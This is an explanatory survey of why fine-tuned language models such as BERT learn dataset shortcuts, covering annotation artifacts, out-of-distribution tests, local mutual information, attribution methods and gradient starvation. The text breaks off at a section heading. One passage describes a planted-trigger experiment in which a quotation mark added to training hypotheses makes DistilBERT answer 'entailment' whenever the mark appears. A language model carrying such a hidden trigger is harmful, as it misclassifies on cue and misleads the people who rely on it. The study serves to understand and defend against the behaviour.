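# Why pretrained language models learn dataset shortcuts before task-relevant features

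## Fine-tuning, shortcut features and the tests that expose them

Shortcut learning is a machine-learning model's tendency to base its predictions on properties that happen to correlate with the right answer in its training data, rather than on the properties that make the answer right. In language models, researchers have mostly studied it by taking a model pretrained on a large body of plain text and fine-tuning it on a labelled dataset for a single task. They find that the model scores well on test examples from the same dataset but badly on examples built differently. For instance, a model trained to judge whether one sentence contradicts another may answer "contradiction" whenever the word "not" appears. This word is a shortcut feature because it predicts the label in the training dataset but not in general. The task-relevant feature is how the meanings of the two sentences relate, which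 determines the label by definition.

Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) reported in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* that language models pick up shortcut features very early in fine-tuning and learn harder material only later. Why this happens is still disputed.

### From pretrained model to classifier

Most of the experiments use BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. It is tiny by current standards but still a common test subject. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018) pretrained it on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, masked most of them, and trained the network to predict the originals from the text on both sides. They also trained it to tell whether one passage followed another in the source text. Neither task needs human labels.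 The trained network turns a text into vectors, one per token. In the smaller version, each vector has 768 numbers and the network has 110 million parameters.

Fine-tuning turns the pretrained network into a classifier. The network takes the two sentences as one sequence, with a special marker token at the front and a separator between them, and its final vector for the front marker serves as a summary of the pair. A new output layer multiplies that vector by a matrix with one row per label, which gives each label k a score z_k. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). The cross-entropy loss is −log p for the correct label, so it is close to zero when that label's probability is near one and large when it is near zero. With three labels, the new layer has only 2,304 weights, and all the other weights start at their pretrained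 values. But gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, adjusts all 110 million parameters. Devlin and colleagues made three passes over the labelled data.

This loss doesn't depend on how the model reaches its answer. If it assigns 99% probability to the correct label for a contradictory pair of sentences, the loss is the same whether the model used the meaning of the sentences or just the word "not".

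### Two tasks, and how people wrote the data

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails a second sentence, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Given the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock," the hypothesis "There are at least three people on a loading dock" must be true, so its label is entailment. "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family" might be true (neutral), and "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" is false (contradiction). These examples come from the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), whose premises are image captions.

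Fact verification is structured like natural language inference, with a claim in place of the hypothesis and evidence in place of the premise. The possible labels are "supports", "refutes" and "not enough information". For example, the correct label for the claim "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers" with the evidence "He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons" is "refutes".

Large datasets for both tasks rely on people to write sentences on request. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, showed crowd workers a line of text and asked for one sentence that was definitely correct about the situation, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. Workers who repeat this task many times find shortcuts. They negate something to get a false sentence, add a motive to get one that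 might be true, and make the premise vaguer to get one that must be true. The three bamboo hypotheses show all three habits. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, gave the resulting patterns their usual name, annotation artifacts. The instructions may also have contributed. SNLI's guidelines illustrated entailment by changing two dogs running through a field to animals outdoors, and "animal" and "outdoors" were later among the words most indicative of entailment.

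Gururangan and colleagues measured the size of the problem by training a simple text classifier, based on single words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise the task is in principle unsolvable, and always guessing the most common label gives about 35% accuracy. The classifier reached 67% on SNLI and between 52% and 54% on the dataset of Williams and colleagues. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, ran the same kind of test on fact verification. Their BERT model received only the claims and reached 61.7%, against a baseline of 33.3%. In their training data, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" were in refuted claims.

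Replacing crowd workers with language models does not remove the artifacts. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting (2024) had GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral 7b write the hypotheses, and BERT classifiers given only those hypotheses scored between 86% and 96%. Cues learned from human-written hypotheses also work on model-written ones. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a hypothesis-only BERT trained on the human-written SNLI was right 88% of the time on GPT-4's hypotheses and 72% on SNLI's own.

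A hypothesis-only classifier's score shows that the dataset contains a shortcut, but not whether a model given both sentences would use it. The classifier has to rely on artifacts because it never sees the premise. The labels themselves are not wrong. Gururangan and colleagues point out that each example can be correct even when the dataset as a whole is skewed.

### The lawyer and the judge

Some shortcuts involve both sentences. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the premise "the lawyer followed the judge" and the hypothesis "the judge followed the lawyer". The premise does not entail the hypothesis, since following is not mutual. To get this right, a classifier has to identify who followed whom in each sentence and detect that the roles have switched. A much simpler procedure is to answer "entailment" whenever every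 word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, which gives the wrong answer here because the two sentences contain the same words.

On the training data, though, the word-overlap shortcut usually gives the right label. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, searched the training set of Williams and colleagues for pairs in which the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. They found 2,158 labelled entailment and 261 with other labels, so the shortcut is right for about 90% of these pairs. The 261 are counterexamples, training examples in which the shortcut feature is present but its usual label is wrong, and in principle they should teach the model to use other features. But 133 of them have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" followed by "I care". A model can classify those correctly by adding a second shortcut,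 "contradiction if only the premise has a negation", and still ignore who did what to whom. That leaves 128 pairs out of 392,702, or about one in 3,000. McCoy and colleagues thought such cases were probably too rare to discourage the shortcut.

### The datasets and their tests

An ordinary test set comes from the same process as the training set, so a shortcut that predicts the label in training also predicts it in testing. To find out which features a model depends on, researchers build out-of-distribution (OOD) tests, in which the training set's shortcut features no longer predict the label. A few datasets and tests recur throughout this literature.

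MNLI (MultiNLI), the NLI dataset of Williams and colleagues, has 392,702 training pairs. Its premises come from ten genres of written and spoken English, five of which appear in the training set. Its hard subset consists of the test pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier of Gururangan and colleagues got wrong. This filter is rough because it can reverse a cue rather than neutralise it. If it removes the contradictions that contain "no", for example, the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses.

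HANS, by McCoy and colleagues, is a set of 30,000 artificial sentence pairs that test for the overlap cue. The premise always contains every word of the hypothesis, but only half the pairs are entailments. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment (a model's "neutral" and "contradiction" both count as the second), so chance accuracy is 50%. A model that always answers "entailment" also gets 50%, so the overall score is easy to misread. BERT was almost always right on the entailed half, but when the subject and object had changed places, as with the lawyer and the judge, its accuracy was 0%, where guessing would have given about 50%. Linguists averaged 97% on the pairs, and crowd workers 76%, with about the same accuracy on both labels. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, later trained BERT on MNLI again and found the same bias with an automated search that started without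 a list of known shortcuts.

The standard dataset for fact verification is *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018). Its annotators wrote 185,445 claims by extracting facts from Wikipedia and altering them. During trials, most annotators struggled to negate a claim except by adding "not", so the researchers changed the interface to discourage this, evidently without full success. Schuster and colleagues built FEVER-Symmetric to correct for this problem in testing. For each original pair of claim and evidence, they wrote a second pair with the opposite facts and the same label, then also paired each claim with the other's evidence. For example, "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers" appears once with evidence that he played 13 seasons there, and once with invented evidence that he played only for the Giants. Because the same claim is false in one pair and true in the other, a classifier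 that reads only claims can do no better than chance.

In CivilComments, a content moderation dataset, the shortcut feature is the mention of an identity, which a classifier may treat as a sign of toxicity. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues released the online comments in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), with crowd workers' notes on which identities each one mentions. The usual version, from the benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020), has about 450,000 comments, each labeled as toxic or non-toxic and marked for mentions of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black.

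CivilComments has no separate OOD test. Researchers instead divide the ordinary test set into groups by label and shortcut feature, and report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Eight identities and two labels make 16 groups, which overlap because one comment can mention several identities. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues applied the measure to MNLI in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), using six groups formed from the three labels and the presence or absence of a negation word. BERT's average accuracy was 82.5%, but its worst-group accuracy was 65.7%.

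The table below shows the gaps between results on ordinary and shortcut-breaking tests. The MNLI and FEVER rows give Du and colleagues' results for BERT, and the CivilComments row gives results for the standard model in *WILDS*.

| Training dataset | Ordinary accuracy | Test that breaks the shortcut | Accuracy there | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.2% | Hard subset | 75.4% | 33% |
| MNLI | 84.2% | HANS | 52.2% | 50% |
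| FEVER | 85.1% | FEVER-Symmetric | 54.0% | 50% |
| CivilComments | 92.2% | Worst group | 56.0% | 50% |

### Learned first, or relied on at the end

All of these scores describe finished models. They are evidence of reliance, meaning how much a model's prediction changes when someone removes or contradicts a feature, but not of the order in which the model learned its features. To study that order, researchers have to compare copies of the model saved during training. Discussions of shortcut learning often conflate reliance with learning order, though claims about each need separate evidence. Du and colleagues, for example, argue both that finished models rely on shortcut words and that models learn those words first during training.

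The feature a network learns first may not be the one it relies on most in the end. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective (2026)* describes a network trained to classify handwritten digits whose colour correlates with the label. The network learns the colour quickly at first, but the shape of the digit becomes dominant later. This distinction matters in practice because some methods for removing shortcuts rest on assumptions about which feature is learned first, and others on assumptions about which feature the trained network uses. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, observe that a popular method called Just Train Twice assumes that networks learn shortcut features faster. Another method, Deep Feature Reweighting, assumes that the network ends up learning both kinds of feature and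 mainly uses the shortcut.

Correlation and training accuracy are poor measures of how much a model relies on a shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava note that the odds of contradiction in MNLI are 2.86 times as high with the word "never" as without it, and that this alone does not show that BERT uses the word. Training accuracy can mislead because a network with enough parameters can memorise the exceptions to a shortcut and still apply the shortcut to new examples. The BERT model of Sagawa and colleagues classified 99.9% of the training examples correctly even in its worst group, so it had fitted nearly all of its counterexamples, but it still failed on a third of the new examples in its worst test group.

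There are three competing explanations for why models learn shortcut features first. The first is that the dataset's word statistics decide the order, because a few words have much higher local mutual information with a label than the rest and the model learns those words first. Local mutual information combines how often a word and a label occur together with how much the word raises the label's probability. The second explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to fit simple functions of the input before complex ones, whatever the words are. The third is that the order depends on pretraining, because fine-tuning picks up the most extractable features first. A feature is more extractable if a classifier needs less data and effort to read it from the pretrained model's representation.

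## The view that word statistics in the dataset decide the order

Crowd workers who write thousands of hypotheses reuse a small stock of words, and those words are unevenly spread over the labels. Du and colleagues proposed in 2021 that this unevenness determines what a fine-tuned model learns first. A few words occur often and lean towards one label, so learning them lowers the training loss quickly. Most other words are too rare or too evenly spread to make much difference early on. If this is right, trained models should respond most to the words with the strongest statistics, and they should get examples containing those words right first.

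### Scoring a word against a label

To measure how strongly a word w goes with a label y, Du and colleagues took over a score that Schuster and colleagues had used on FEVER, local mutual information (LMI):

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log( p(y|w) / p(y) )

The first factor, p(w, y), is the share of all word occurrences in the dataset that are w under label y. Inside the logarithm, p(y|w) is the share of w's occurrences that come with label y, and p(y) is the label's overall share. The logarithm is positive if the word makes the label more likely, zero if it makes no difference and negative if it makes the label less likely.

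An example with invented counts shows how the two factors trade off. Suppose a dataset has a million words and three equally common labels. The word "not" occurs 10,000 times, 6,000 of them in contradictions. Then p(w, y) is 0.006 and p(y|w) is 0.6, so the LMI is 0.006 × log(0.6 / 0.333), or about 0.0035 with natural logarithms. A rare word occurs 20 times, always in contradictions. Its LMI is 0.00002 × log(1 / 0.333), or about 0.00002. "Not" scores about 160 times higher, even though it is wrong four times in ten and the rare word is never wrong. Schuster and colleagues chose LMI because ranking words by p(y|w) alone favours rare ones, since a word that occurs only once always has a p(y|w) of 1 for its label.

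Du and colleagues describe the counts loosely, giving the number of unique words as the divisor in p(w, y) and the total number of words in the training set as the divisor in p(y|w). The first error doesn't change the ranking, because it divides every score by the same wrong constant, but the second would invalidate the measure. In the invented example, p(y|w) for "not" would be 6,000 in a million, far below the base rate of one third, and "not" would rank below the rare word. Schuster and colleagues avoid both errors by using the number of occurrences of all words or phrases as the divisor in p(w, y) and the number of occurrences of w as the divisor in p(y|w).

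The name comes from information theory. *AmbiFC* (2021), which presents another fact-checking dataset, describes LMI as the joint probability multiplied by the pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm in the formula. Adding up the LMI of every word with every label gives the mutual information between words and labels:

I(W; Y) = Σ_w Σ_y p(w, y) · log( p(y|w) / p(y) )

This sum measures how much, on average, seeing one word from an example reduces uncertainty about the example's label. It also equals the largest possible drop in cross-entropy loss for a classifier that starts by predicting the label base rates and then learns to use that one word. Each LMI value is one term of the sum, so a word-label pair with a high value contributes a lot to the drop.

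### A steep head and a long tail

For each label, ranking all the words by their LMI with that label gives a curve that starts high, falls steeply and then runs almost flat for thousands of words. Du and colleagues call this a long-tailed distribution and define its head as the top 5% of words, a cutoff they chose because it captured most of the shortcut words they knew of.

The most frequent tokens in MNLI and FEVER include stop words (such as "the" and "is"), punctuation, numbers and the words annotators use to write false sentences, such as "not", "no", "never" and "only". Most words that describe a sentence's topic are rare. MNLI covers so many topics that a word like "Hellenistic" is unlikely to appear many times with any one label.

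The FEVER values have the expected shape. For refuted claims, the top-ranked two-word phrase in the list of Schuster and colleagues is "did not", with an LMI of 0.001478. The second, "yet to", has half that score, and the tenth, "not have", has a quarter. The ranking also carries over to the development set. For the top 50 to 100 phrases, the share of refuted claims in the training set correlates with the share in the development set at between 0.8 and 0.5, and the correlation drops off at around rank 400.

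Not every phrase at the top of the list is a useful cue. "To be" ranks eighth on the same FEVER list, but it goes with a refuted claim only half the time. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) gives a starker example from SNLI, where "in the" has the highest LMI for contradiction. It occurs 33,127 times, 42% of them in contradictions, against a base rate of about a third. "Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, practically always in contradictions, but ranks only sixth. Román Jaimes proposed replacing the frequency in the formula with its logarithm, which puts "nobody is" first and raises the number of negation phrases in the top 15 from one to five. This matters for the statistics view because a model that responds to a word at the top of the standard list may be responding to "in" or "the", which hardly predict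 anything.

How steep the head is depends on who wrote the sentences. Du and colleagues expected the long tail to be less pronounced in datasets with naturally occurring inputs. *AmbiFC* fits that expectation. Its claims come from real questions, and classifiers given only the claims reached 62.2%, compared with 60.5% for always choosing the most common label. The head is steeper in sentences written by language models. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* lists words that are both frequent and reliable predictors of the label. In 133,629 hypotheses by GPT-4, "swimming" occurs 16,281 times, 92% of them in contradictions. In an equally large sample of human-written SNLI hypotheses, "Nobody" is about as reliable but occurs only 592 times. A simple classifier restricted to the ten most informative words passed 60% on each of the model-written datasets but barely beat always choosing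 the most common label on SNLI.

### Why a high score should mean early learning

LMI describes a dataset, and by itself it implies nothing about the order in which a network learns. A very simple classifier shows how the two could be connected. Suppose it has one weight for each pairing of word and label, adds up the weights of the words it sees, and starts with every weight at zero, so that it gives each of three labels a probability of one third. The first step of gradient descent then changes the weight between w and y by an amount proportional to

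p(w) · ( p(y|w) − 1/3 )

This is the word's frequency times the amount by which it raises the label's probability, two quantities that LMI also combines. With the invented counts above, the step for "not" is 200 times as large as the step for the rare word. The classifier would use "not" long before it learned anything from the rare word, even though the rare word predicts the label perfectly.

Theory gives a similar result for some deeper networks. Saxe and colleagues showed in 2019 that such networks learn features in descending order of how much variance in the training data each one explains. For example, they learn the distinction between plants and animals before the one between birds and fish. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025), a study of why language models fail to carry facts from one language to another, draws on this result but proposes that a feature's footprint in the network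 also depends on how easy the feature is to extract.

BERT is much more complicated than a table of word weights, and it shares weights between words. The usual optimiser also weakens the argument. Adam, which Du and colleagues used, rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, which partly evens out the difference between common and rare features. They report that models still learned shortcut examples early with plain stochastic gradient descent, so the pattern does not seem to depend on the optimiser.

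### What the trained model responds to

To test whether models prefer the head, Du and colleagues needed a score for how much each word contributes to a prediction. They used integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed to fix a defect of ordinary gradients. A gradient measures how much the output would change if an input number changed very slightly. Once the output has levelled off, the gradient is zero, even for the input that brought it there. The method works as follows:

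1. Choose a baseline input that stands for the absence of information. For text this is usually a set of vectors filled with zeros.
2. Move from the baseline to the real input in m equal steps along a straight line, so that after k steps every number has covered k/m of the distance.
3. At each step, compute the gradient of the output, such as the probability of a label, with respect to every input number.
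4. Average these gradients over the m steps, and multiply each average by the difference between the real input and the baseline.

For input number i this gives

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · (1/m) · Σ_k ∂F( x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) ) / ∂x_i

where x is the real input, x′ the baseline and F the output. Take an output that rises in step with its single input until both reach 1, and then stays at 1. For an input of 2 the ordinary gradient is zero, which suggests that the input is irrelevant. On the way from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second. The average is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is exactly how much the output changed. In general, the scores of all the inputs add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5%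 of the exact value.

Du and colleagues used 50 steps, a baseline of zeros and the probability of the correct label. They combined the 768 numbers at each word position into one score by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. This score is never negative, so a word that lowers the probability of the correct label can rank as high as one that raises it.

They also replaced the usual single output layer with a small network that reads BERT's output vectors. This classification head consists of a bidirectional LSTM, which processes a sequence one position at a time, followed by pooling and two further layers. They computed integrated gradients only through this head, so the score for the position of "not" measures how much the head uses BERT's output vector at that position. BERT's twelve layers have already mixed information from both sentences into that vector.

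The table shows how often the highest-scoring words in a training example belonged to the head of the distribution.

| Words considered | MNLI | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| The top word | 25.3% | 10.8% |
| At least one of the top two | 51.3% | 26.9% |
| At least one of the top three | 66.0% | 31.4% |

Du and colleagues took these figures as evidence that models overuse words with high LMI. That conclusion requires a comparison with chance, and the chance level is not 5%. The head is 5% of the distinct words, but it contains many of the most common ones, and in English a few percent of the distinct words make up most of any running text. A word picked at random from an MNLI pair could well fall in the head more than a quarter of the time. On the statistics view, one would also expect a strong preference for the head in FEVER, where claims alone reveal a great deal about the label, yet the FEVER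 rates are less than half those for MNLI, or close to half, in every row.

The attribution method, integrated gradients, may also be unreliable. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted artificial tokens that determined the label, confirmed that models used them almost perfectly, and then checked which attribution methods ranked the planted token first. With a zero baseline and probabilities as the output, integrated gradients succeeded in BERT only 29%, 59% and 41% of the time on three datasets, compared with 93%, 78% and 100% in an LSTM. The size of the ordinary gradient, a cruder measure, succeeded 99% of the time in BERT. In Du and colleagues' setup, the path runs through an LSTM but starts from vectors that BERT has already processed, so neither the BERT nor the LSTM rates carry over directly.

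Better evidence comes from a separate group, Du, Yan and colleagues (2022), who studied Chinese question matching in *Less Learn Shortcut*. The task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. They called a word biased if it occurred in at least three training examples and at least 80% of them had the same label. They then scored words with LIME, which removes words at random from an input and fits a simple linear model to the resulting changes in the prediction. Biased words were among the four highest-scoring words about 80% of the time on two of the three test sets and 68% of the time on the third, well above the rates for randomly chosen words. LIME can also be a safer tool here. In the tests by Bastings and colleagues, it found the single planted token in BERT at least 97% of the time when it used at least 1,000 altered copies of each input and replaced removed words with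 the token for unknown words.

This supports the broad claim that models respond to words that correlate with a label. It supports LMI less strongly, because the definition of a biased word mostly ignores frequency. A word that occurs only three times qualifies if all three occurrences have the same label, and with two equally common labels this happens by chance a quarter of the time.

### One sentence out of two

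Du and colleagues also checked which of the two sentences contained the top-scoring word. In MNLI, that word was in the hypothesis for 75.8% of entailments, 94.6% of contradictions and 96.3% of neutral pairs. In FEVER, it was in the claim for 99.4% of supported claims, 99.9% of refuted ones and 83.8% of those without enough information. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses and claims, so these sentences contain the artifacts.

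Chance is less of a problem here because hypotheses and claims are usually shorter than the texts they go with, so a random choice would land in them less than half the time. Position does not explain the result either. In the examples that Du and colleagues print, the claim comes first in FEVER and the hypothesis comes second in MNLI, but the model gives more weight to the crowd worker's sentence in both.

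In the same study, BERT reached 85.1% on FEVER with both texts, 67.2% with the claim alone and 28.6% with the evidence alone. The evidence is useless by itself but adds almost 18 points when combined with the claim, so the model given both texts must be using the evidence for many examples. Even a model that compared the two texts properly might put most weight on one word in the claim, the one that the evidence confirms or rules out.

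Individual examples are stronger evidence for this view. In one MNLI example, the premise refers to "increasing national saving to 19", the hypothesis is "national savings are 18 now", and the correct label is contradiction. The model predicted entailment with a probability of 0.67, and its attribution concentrated on the number 18, a type of token common in the head. Such cases illustrate the behaviour but do not show how common it is.

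### Feeding the shortcut examples first

The evidence so far concerns finished models. To study the order of learning, Du and colleagues gave every MNLI training example a shortcut degree, a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to encourage shortcut learning, and split the training set in half by score. They trained BERT on the high-scoring half first and the low-scoring, "hard" half second, and also in the reverse order. They measured validation accuracy ten times during the first epoch (one pass through the training data).

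When the shortcut half came first, validation loss fell and accuracy rose over the first five checks. When the hard half began, loss rose again and accuracy dropped. Du and colleagues concluded that in normal training, where examples arrive in random order, the model learns examples with strong shortcut features first and harder ones later.

Du and colleagues froze the encoder, meaning all of BERT except the classification head, for the whole first epoch. They did this because the head starts with random weights, and early training on it can damage the pretrained encoder. Only the head was therefore learning during all ten checks, and it has about 1.1 million parameters, roughly 1% as many as the encoder. The experiment shows how quickly a small, initially untrained network can learn to extract different features from vectors that pretraining had already fixed.

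Freezing the encoder considerably narrows the claim this result can support. The result is equally compatible with two explanations: the model learns frequent, label-linked words first, or pretraining makes such words easy to read from the encoder, while a relation between two sentences becomes readable only after the encoder has adapted. With the encoder frozen, the model has little chance to learn that relation before the words. To show that the pretrained model learns shortcuts first, the experiment would have to let all the weights change from the start.

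The split is also partly circular. An example gets a higher shortcut degree if the model's prediction and attributions after the first epoch already match those of the finished model. By construction, the model learns such examples early, so its fast progress on them in the first epoch is expected. The validation set also contains the same shortcuts as the training set, so learning them raises validation accuracy regardless of how the model handles harder examples.

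Du, Yan and colleagues ran a cleaner version, in which the split did not depend on a model's behaviour. They divided 238,766 question pairs only by whether a pair contained a biased word, which 41% did. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa (a later model of the same type with longer pretraining) and ERNIE with the standard classification setup, and they report no frozen phase. When the biased examples came first, the training loss of all three models fell faster than with shuffled data, then rose slightly when the unbiased examples began. When the biased examples came last, each model's loss fell slowly until training reached them, then dropped faster.

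*Less Learn Shortcut* provides the best support for the view that word statistics decide the order of learning, because word counts alone predicted which examples a fully trainable model would fit quickly. However, it compares groups of examples rather than features. Examples with a biased word might be easier for some other reason, such as how many words the two questions share, which the study identifies as another shortcut for this task.

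Mengnan Du later took a broader view. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022), a review he led, repeats the long-tail finding and adds that reading-comprehension models learned their shortcut within the first few training iterations. But it lists skewed training data as only one of three sources of shortcut learning, along with the pretrained model and the fine-tuning procedure.

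### A planted quotation mark

Studying a dataset's existing cues leaves room for doubt about which one a model uses, so Du and colleagues also planted their own. They put a straight double quotation mark, which is rare in the dataset, at the start of the hypothesis in 10% of MNLI's entailment examples, about 13,000 pairs. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the modified data, then tested it on MNLI's hard subset with the mark added to every hypothesis.

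The model labelled all of these test pairs "entailment", so its accuracy was 100% on true entailments and 0% on contradictions and neutral pairs. On ordinary MNLI examples without the mark, it scored 81.96%, against 82.37% for a model trained on unaltered data, so normal testing would not have revealed the problem. The mark even overrode the dataset's own shortcuts. For the hypothesis "the record gave no context regarding the legal question", the model predicted "contradiction" with a probability of 1.00, but adding the mark in front changed its prediction to "entailment" with a probability of 0.97.

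This is a much stronger measure of reliance than the attribution scores, because only the mark changed and the predictions changed with it. It also fits the ranking by LMI. The mark occurs thousands of times, almost always with entailment, which gives it a far higher LMI than any natural cue in the dataset. The formula implies that the model should learn nothing from a cue that appears in every example, since p(y|w) would then equal p(y) and the logarithm would be zero. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in newer language models. The learned link between an inserted cue and a behaviour was strongest when an intermediate share of the training data contained the cue, and close to zero when all of it did.

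The planted mark cannot separate the three explanations because it fits all of them. It has the highest LMI, it is about the simplest rule a network could learn, and it is easy to read from BERT's vectors because it is a single distinctive token at a fixed position. The test was also run after training had finished, so it can show that the model relies on the mark but not when the model learned it.

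A purely statistical account has a more basic difficulty. LMI ranks words, and the task-relevant feature is a relation between two sentences, so it does not appear in the ranking. If it were scored on the same principle, it would rank first. The relation determines the label, so knowing it removes all the uncertainty about three equally common labels, which is log 3, or about 1.10. Knowing whether a pair has the quotation mark removes about 0.04. A learner that took the most informative feature first would start with the relation and would not need the mark.

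Word statistics can therefore explain why a model learns "not" before a rarer word, but they cannot explain why it learns either word before the relation. To explain that, Du and colleagues also assume that simplicity bias makes training favour the simple features that reduce the loss most.

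## The view that gradient descent fits simple rules first

A rule about one word is simpler than a rule about how two sentences relate, and gradient descent may learn it first for that reason alone. If so, networks trained on images or numerical data should also learn simpler rules first. Most of the evidence comes from such data because researchers can control how simple each feature is and how well it predicts the label.

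### Simple features against better predictors

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's simplicity by counting the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. A linear feature is a number that is positive for one class and negative for the other, so one cut-off is enough. In a banded feature, the two classes alternate along the number line, so five bands require four cut-offs.

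In one experiment, researchers trained networks on examples with one linear feature and 49 five-band features, each of which determines the label by itself. To measure how much the networks relied on a feature, they shuffled its values across examples, which breaks its link with the label. Accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the linear feature but did not change when they shuffled all 49 banded features at once. The networks could learn the banded features, since they reached 100% accuracy on the same amount of data when the linear feature was missing.

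In another experiment, Shah and colleagues made the simple, linear feature the worse predictor by adding noise that limited its accuracy to 95%. They combined it with seven-band features that each predicted the label perfectly. The networks still used only the linear feature and scored about 95% on new examples. Predictive strength does not easily explain this result, because a learner that chose the most predictive feature would have ignored the linear one. The networks' training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, so they had somehow fitted most of the training examples that the linear feature gets wrong without learning the bands.

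The same thing happened with pictures. Each image showed a handwritten zero or one above a photo of a car or a truck, and each digit always appeared with the same type of vehicle. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photos.

Counting cut-offs can measure the simplicity of a feature that is a number on a line, but not of one like "the hypothesis follows from the premise". Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, observe that earlier work used partly artificial datasets because the field had no general definition of a feature. The shuffling tests are also run on trained networks, so they measure which features a network relies on, not the order in which it learned them. Shah and colleagues come closer to showing order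 by proving that, in a network with one hidden layer, the weights on a linear feature grow large within a few steps while those on a three-band feature barely move from their starting values.

### How an early lead starves the other features

The usual explanation for such one-sided reliance is gradient starvation. Once a network classifies most examples correctly with one feature, the loss on those examples is small, so they contribute little gradient for learning other features.

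A small calculation shows the size of the effect. Take two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, and a network with output f. The cross-entropy loss for one example is then log(1 + exp(−yf)). The product yf is the margin, which is positive when the answer is right and large when the network is also confident. The example pushes on the output with a strength of

1 / (1 + exp(yf))

This is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.02 at a margin of 4.

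Now let the output be f = a·s + b·c. The shortcut feature s is +1 or −1 and matches the label in 90% of examples, and the task-relevant feature c always matches it. Suppose the network has so far learned only the shortcut, so b is still zero. The weight a stops growing when the pull of the many examples it gets right balances the pull of the few it gets wrong, which happens at a = log 9, or about 2.2. By then, the average push on b has fallen from 0.5 to 0.18. Half of the remaining push comes from the counterexamples, though they are only a tenth of the data. When they are rarer, there is much less push left:

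| Share of counterexamples | Weight at which the shortcut settles | Remaining push on the task-relevant feature |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 36% of its initial value |
| 1% | 4.6 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.4% |

The calculation starts with the shortcut already ahead. Starvation can preserve that lead, but something else has to produce it. If both weights start at zero, the push on b is 0.5 and the push on a is only 0.4, so the task-relevant feature grows faster.

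Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, developed the idea for networks trained with cross-entropy loss. By their definition, one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens whenever two features of unequal strength overlap in the training data. The proof covers two-class problems and a linearised network, whose output is approximated as a linear function of its parameters. Training such a network only reweights a fixed set of features.

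They illustrate the consequence with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can get every answer in the book right by following the arrows, and after that, training no longer pushes it to learn chess. They think the problem is that the network stops there, not that it learns the arrows.

Pezeshki and colleagues tested this on images of digits, with 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so the digit's shape could give at most 75% accuracy. The digit's colour matched the label 80% to 90% of the time in training, but only 10% of the time in the OOD test. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on that test. They then added a penalty on large outputs, which stops the network from becoming so confident that the gradient disappears. Accuracy rose to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images. On blank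 coloured images, the networks with and without the penalty did equally badly, so the penalty had let the network learn the shapes but had not removed the shortcut.

This is good evidence for starvation, but it is not evidence that simplicity caused the model to learn colour first, because colour was also the better predictor in training. The penalty was also tuned on the test data, which weakens the evidence for starvation.

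### When the label is an XOR of two coordinates

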